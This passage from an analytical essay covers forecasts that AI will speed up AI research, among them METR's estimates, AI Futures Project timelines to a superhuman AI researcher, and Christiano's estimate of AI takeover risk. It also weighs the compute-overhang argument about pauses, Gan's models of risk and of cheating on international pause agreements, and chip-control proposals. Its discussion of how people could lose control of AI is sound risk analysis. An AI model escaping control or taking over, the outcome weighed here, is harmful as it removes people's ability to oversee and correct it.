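times as fast. This is 3 if software accounted for half of past progress, and 2.5 if it accounted for two thirds. Cotra allows for uncertainty in METR's figures by using a range of 2 to 3.

The second step is to estimate how much labour would have to increase to produce the software speed-up. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and that AI adds no experiment compute. Labour then has to increase by the square of the increase in software progress, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers who have worked faster for several months have also already made more of the easy discoveries, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the current increase in labour is 10 times, while Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

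Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people.

The third step also explains why faster progress doesn't automatically last. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by hiring people and buying chips fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If the rate of progress doubles, difficulty rises twice as fast, but companies don't hire twice as fast. AI therefore has to keep getting more useful just to maintain the new rate.

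Suppose software efficiency was tripling every year and each doubling took twice as much research as the one before. AI then suddenly doubles the pace of software progress, but never becomes any more helpful. If staff and chips keep growing as they did before, the growth equation gives the following:

| Time after AI's help arrives | Pace of software progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| At once | 2 times |
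| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | 1.06 times |

AI keeps improving in this example, so it would probably become more helpful too. Progress holds steady if AI's usefulness rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, and accelerates if it rises faster. In July, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9%, less than the roughly 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

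The newer staff reports don't clearly change this. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 4 times in April and 12 times by November. On dprkay's chart, Anthropic's scores rise by 29 points a year, or about 16 points over that period. If a point means much the same on both indexes, each point still made staff only about 7% more productive. But the two sets of answers may not be comparable, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimate to infer that each point has recently been adding more than before.

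Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the feedback is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that companies have to spend exponentially more to keep the same pace. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

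In September, before METR's report, Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. A doubling at one company falls short of that, but it is more than many well-informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Naam's estimate of the feedback's strength could still be right, because a faster pace doesn't show how much of the speed-up would last if the number of staff and chips stopped growing.

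### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

METR's report led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, about the same as attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

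By this measure the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the same group had found that progress was slower than in the scenario. The two findings are compatible because the August comparison covered many predictions, including test scores and company finances, while the newer one covers only how much AI speeds up AI research.

The forecast focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. In November he and all his co-authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. The SAR forecast assumes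 that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing research ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
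| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods depend heavily on METR's assessment and other information from Anthropic. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, several of them are wrong for the same reason. The February date is especially unreliable. It comes from the few simulations that matched an outcome to which the model had given a very low probability, and such a mismatch can mean that the model is wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast became later. However, most of the simple methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, which would bring SAR forward.

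The August formula gives a date of around April 2027 for the Automated Coder if it starts in November 2026 with Cotra's tenfold speed-up instead of Kokotajlo's twofold one. That is just over five months after the start. Cotra's figure covers all research labour, and AI probably speeds up programming by more.

METR's *Notes* lists an earlier forecast with a longer timeline. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. His version predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

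### Christiano, Erdil and Kokotajlo

In 2018 Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world long before superintelligence, but he now takes a very short takeoff seriously. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if development continued on its current course without slowing. He put the risk of AI taking over within the next year at around 10%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers went at full speed without precautions that slowed them down.

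If that one-in-three outcome happened, it would probably be a fast takeoff by his 2018 definition, since world output would take far longer than four years to double at recent growth rates.

Ege Erdil, whose work at Epoch AI stressed the limits set by experiments, is now at Google DeepMind. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but by the end of 2027 he expects AI to beat any game on Steam, an online shop, and to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed.

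Erdil says he disagrees with both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about the software feedback loop. He doubts that, with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, better AI could improve software by many factors of ten before progress fades. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research by about 2027, and expects progress to accelerate a lot after that. He thinks current weaknesses, such as AI needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly.

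Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about extrapolation. Both could accept METR's figures and still differ, because nobody has observed fully automated AI research with a fixed number of chips. Their views are also closer than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. Erdil's 20% is high enough that both agree the world needs a plan for it.

### Research without a clear test

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. If AI research also has good automatic tests, recent gains should carry over to it quickly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a follow-up to an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030, Patel (2026) argues that AI research does have such tests.

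One reader said that AI was doing nothing like this at his own job. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at most work, but he thinks it could become very good at machine learning research while remaining poor at, say, video editing. That research would then improve AI in general, and might produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Cindy Wu raised the harder objection that before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that measures the right thing and can't be gamed. Wu thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that several good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. Methods that succeed on one measure often help elsewhere. The transformer began as a way to improve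 translation, and researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

Wu also thought Patel was too quick to assume that AI would produce the necessary data. Patel replies with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main training run than better designs did. Most of the data improvement came from better filtering and better ways to generate artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too. This is a good answer for the main training run, but it applies less to later training on long projects, where somebody still has to decide what counts as success.

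METR tested something close to Wu's point in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to those METR uses to measure time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks needing judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

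Wu says AI research depends on the skill of designing useful tests, so this result is evidence against full automation being only months away. But it describes the models of late 2026. Lifland and colleagues expect AI's research judgement to keep improving, and the disagreement is over whether it will improve as quickly as coding did.

The next few models should also give some evidence of what caused Anthropic's acceleration. If it came mainly from reasoning training, scores should keep rising steadily at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If it is coming from AI doing research and the feedback is strong, scores should rise faster and faster during 2027. A steady rate would be harder to interpret, because AI could also be speeding up research just enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

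## 2023 to 2026: whether a pause in training would enlarge the surplus

Several forecasters who predicted fully automated AI research in 2027 have called for a pause as a result. One objection is that if developers stop training better AI while factories keep making chips, the next system will have more hardware to run on. When training resumes, progress that would have taken years could arrive in one jump. On this view, building AGI early is safer, because each copy then takes up more of the world's computing power and takeoff is slower. Sandberg argued in 2010 that an early singularity would be softer for much the same reason.

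Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, adopted the argument in 2023, suggesting that shorter timelines with less surplus hardware might be safer. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call this a hollow excuse for racing ahead, because Altman then hurried to build far more computing hardware. In 2024, news outlets reported that he hoped to raise as much as $7 trillion for chip production. Producing more chips adds to the stock that building AGI sooner was supposed to limit.

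A defender of Altman could answer that progress stays gradual because developers use each new AI cluster as soon as it is ready. This reasonably addresses the worry about a jump, but it doesn't reduce the number of copies those clusters could run.

### Three years of extra chips

Suppose installed computing doubles every year, and a company can run a million copies of its best model when a three-year pause begins. By the end of the pause, the company has 2³ = 8 times as much computing and can run eight million copies. If λ is 0.6 in the growth equation, eight million copies would do research about 3.5 times as fast as one million, provided nothing else slowed the research.

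The company could also train a new model on the larger cluster. A run of the same length would use eight times as much computation. By DeepMind's rule, the new model should have about 2.8 times as many parameters and train on 2.8 times as much data. Generating each token would then take 2.8 times as much computation, so the cluster could run either eight million copies of the old model or about 2.8 million copies of the new, better one.

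Measured in factors of ten, an eightfold increase in computing covers slightly less than a quarter of Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between automating 20% of cognitive tasks and automating all of them. If computing grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, it would grow 36-fold in three years and cover almost two fifths of the gap. If the pause banned large training runs but let other research continue, and algorithms improved threefold a year, the eightfold increase in computing would become a 216-fold increase in effective compute.

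Most of these chips would have existed without the pause. Developers would have used them to train a somewhat better model each year, and people would have had time to react to each one. Delay alone doesn't remove those intermediate models, because if training, research and chip production all stopped for three years, everyone would resume where they had left off.

### Replies to the objection

Governments could therefore extend a pause to chip production. This is harder than stopping a few large training runs, because people would still want to use existing AI, which runs on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving current applications. As long as demand for those applications grows, companies will want to buy more chips.

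Developers also might not use the whole surplus at once. Many of the new chips would be serving customers, and a company would lose revenue by moving them all to training. It might lack the data for a much larger run, or have trouble managing a cluster eight times the size of any it had used. But competition would push companies to solve these problems quickly, so this reply is weak unless regulators limit how fast training can grow after the pause.

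Yudkowsky and Soares point out that racing ahead wouldn't avoid a surplus, because the training cluster can run copies as soon as training ends. By the earlier estimates, it could run hundreds of thousands or millions of them. A three-year pause would multiply that number by eight in the example, but the surplus would be large even without a pause. The extra factor matters more if the first AGI needs so much compute that its owner could otherwise run only a few thousand copies.

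They also think the time is valuable in itself. Nobody knows how to make AI reliably care about what its developers want, and Soares has argued that some of the work of solving this has to happen in sequence, so adding researchers later can't fully replace the extra years. If AI research has the same limit, that would slow takeoff too. But safety research may well be harder to divide among researchers, because AI researchers can often test quickly whether a model has become more capable, but have no comparable test of whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

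### Pausing and resuming

The economist Li Gan put several of these arguments into equations in November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models one developer from the point at which AI automates programming until it is better than top experts at virtually everything. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgements that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower risks, with medians of 5% to 10%. The model assumes, based on past growth in training runs, that the developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer uses half of it to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

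The developer's progress follows

pace = φ × √(computing used for capability research)

where φ is how productive research is with the current AI, and rises tenfold over the period. Quadrupling the computing doubles the pace.

If the developer pauses for a year at the start, its computing quadruples. When it resumes spending half its computing on capability research, it works twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. By Gan's equations, the remaining development then takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so the year-long pause delays the end by only about five months. If computing instead doubles yearly and the pause lasts three years, the same equations give a takeoff of about seven and a half months, down from 18. The objection to pausing is at least right that takeoff is shorter if developers resume without restrictions.

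In Gan's model, a pause can lower the risk even though it shortens the takeoff. The risk falls from 75% to about 70% with a one-year pause, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. Part of the risk comes from each month in which a powerful AI exists, and the pause reduces the number of months the developer spends with the most powerful ones. The rest comes from each increase in capability, and Gan assumes that this part doesn't depend on how fast the increase happens. People who worry about a surplus would reject that assumption, because they think a sudden increase is more dangerous than a gradual one. Gan acknowledges that the pause could raise the risk if they are right. A pause that starts after about month 13 also raises the risk, because the developer is then waiting with an AI that is already dangerous.

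The developer could use the extra chips for customers or safety instead of going faster. Because hardware grows during a one-year pause, the developer can then repeat its original 18-month schedule using an eighth of its computing instead of half. If it moves its capability computing to safety research during the pause and then follows the old schedule, the risk falls to 15%. If it devotes all its computing to safety during the pause, and everything it can spare afterwards, the risk falls to 2%, but customers get nothing for two and a half years.

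These large reductions depend on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a system of independent risk assessments would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. In the model, keeping the risk below about 5% a month requires safety research to make the final AI about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing is devoted to safety, so the total is about 17 months. A developer that may finish at most a year late has 30 months. A regulator who imposed both limits would have to assume that safety research is at least about 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, because below that level no schedule can meet them.

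Gan also assumes that the developer obeys the rules. A company limited to an eighth of its computing power could finish much sooner by secretly using half, so regulators would have to enforce limits after the pause as well as during it.

### A secret restart

Hardware growth also makes a pause harder to maintain between rival countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a 36-month pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up. Its computing power keeps doubling every six months, so it would catch up faster if it broke the agreement later, even though neither country's AI had improved during the pause.

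Whether the follower cheats depends on how likely the leader is to notice in time to respond. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 for an open race, which is what follows if the other side catches it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 32%. As the time available for detection shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive:

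| Months into the pause | Time needed to catch up | Detection rate needed, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

At the monitoring cost Gan chose, neither country would pay for a monitoring rate above 0.056. They would reach that limit at month 18.9 and would no longer choose to cooperate after that. If computing doubled every three months, they would reach it at month 10.9. Halving the monitoring cost would extend cooperation to month 31.8, and verified safety research in both countries would extend it to month 25.5. If computing stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time wouldn't shrink, which is another reason to include chip production in the agreement.

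Rivals have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement to begin at Gan's monitoring cost. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. In Gan's equations, a rival that is six months behind, has a ninth of the leader's computing and cannot copy anything would take about 11 months to catch up at the start of a pause. Copying or theft would shorten that time.

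The date of 18.9 months is only an illustration, since Gan made up the payoffs and monitoring costs. The model also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level first after its scheduled restart. If only the final level mattered, this kind of cheating wouldn't benefit the follower. But whatever the exact payoffs, a fixed gap in AI ability gives less protection as both sides acquire more chips.

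### What the 2026 proposals do about hardware

Christiano's call for a pause is mainly about algorithms. In his November interview with Patel, he argued that AI companies should stop algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. He warned that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence midway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down if their own AI became dangerous. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the condition for resuming as having both security and alignment ready.

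A pause in algorithmic progress alone would still allow hardware to accumulate. At recent rates, new chips would increase effective compute about 3.3-fold a year, compared with about tenfold from chips and algorithms together. If companies kept training larger models with existing methods, they would use the chips as they arrived, and there would be no large jump later. If they also stopped training, the surplus would grow until security and alignment were ready.

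In November Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project called for a broader pause, across the industry, followed by an international agreement. The group's August proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, included a temporary pause during which companies would use all their computing to serve customers. The chips would be busy, but companies could move them back to research afterwards. According to Gan, the group itself has warned that computing left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended.

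Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a partial slowdown that could start in January 2027. Companies would use no more than 15% of their computing to make AI more capable, and independent auditors would check how they used the rest. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Because the cap is a share of each company's computing, it weakens as hardware grows. A company that cut its share from 64%, the figure in their example, to 15% would return to its original amount of research computing in about 15 months if its total computing grew 3.3-fold a year. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably not be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

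The main candidates are the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, known as Plan S, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating one of these plans with China. Amodei, to whom Lifland was replying, favours slowing down but thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

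Plan A deals with hardware in the most detail. In the scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, including a five-year pause at the level of top human experts. Inspectors count chips, and developers may train AI only in audited clusters. If the agreement breaks down, each country can destroy the computing capacity the other has added since the agreement began, for example with remote kill switches. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan also allows for limiting consumer chips, or redesigning them so they can't train AI, if production approaches twice its current level.

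Destroying new chips would prevent a surplus from speeding up a race if the agreement collapsed, but it wouldn't remove the surplus at a planned restart. If computing power doubled every year during the five-year pause, developers would have 32 times as much by the end. Takeoff could still be slow if countries kept limiting how much of it developers could use for AI research.
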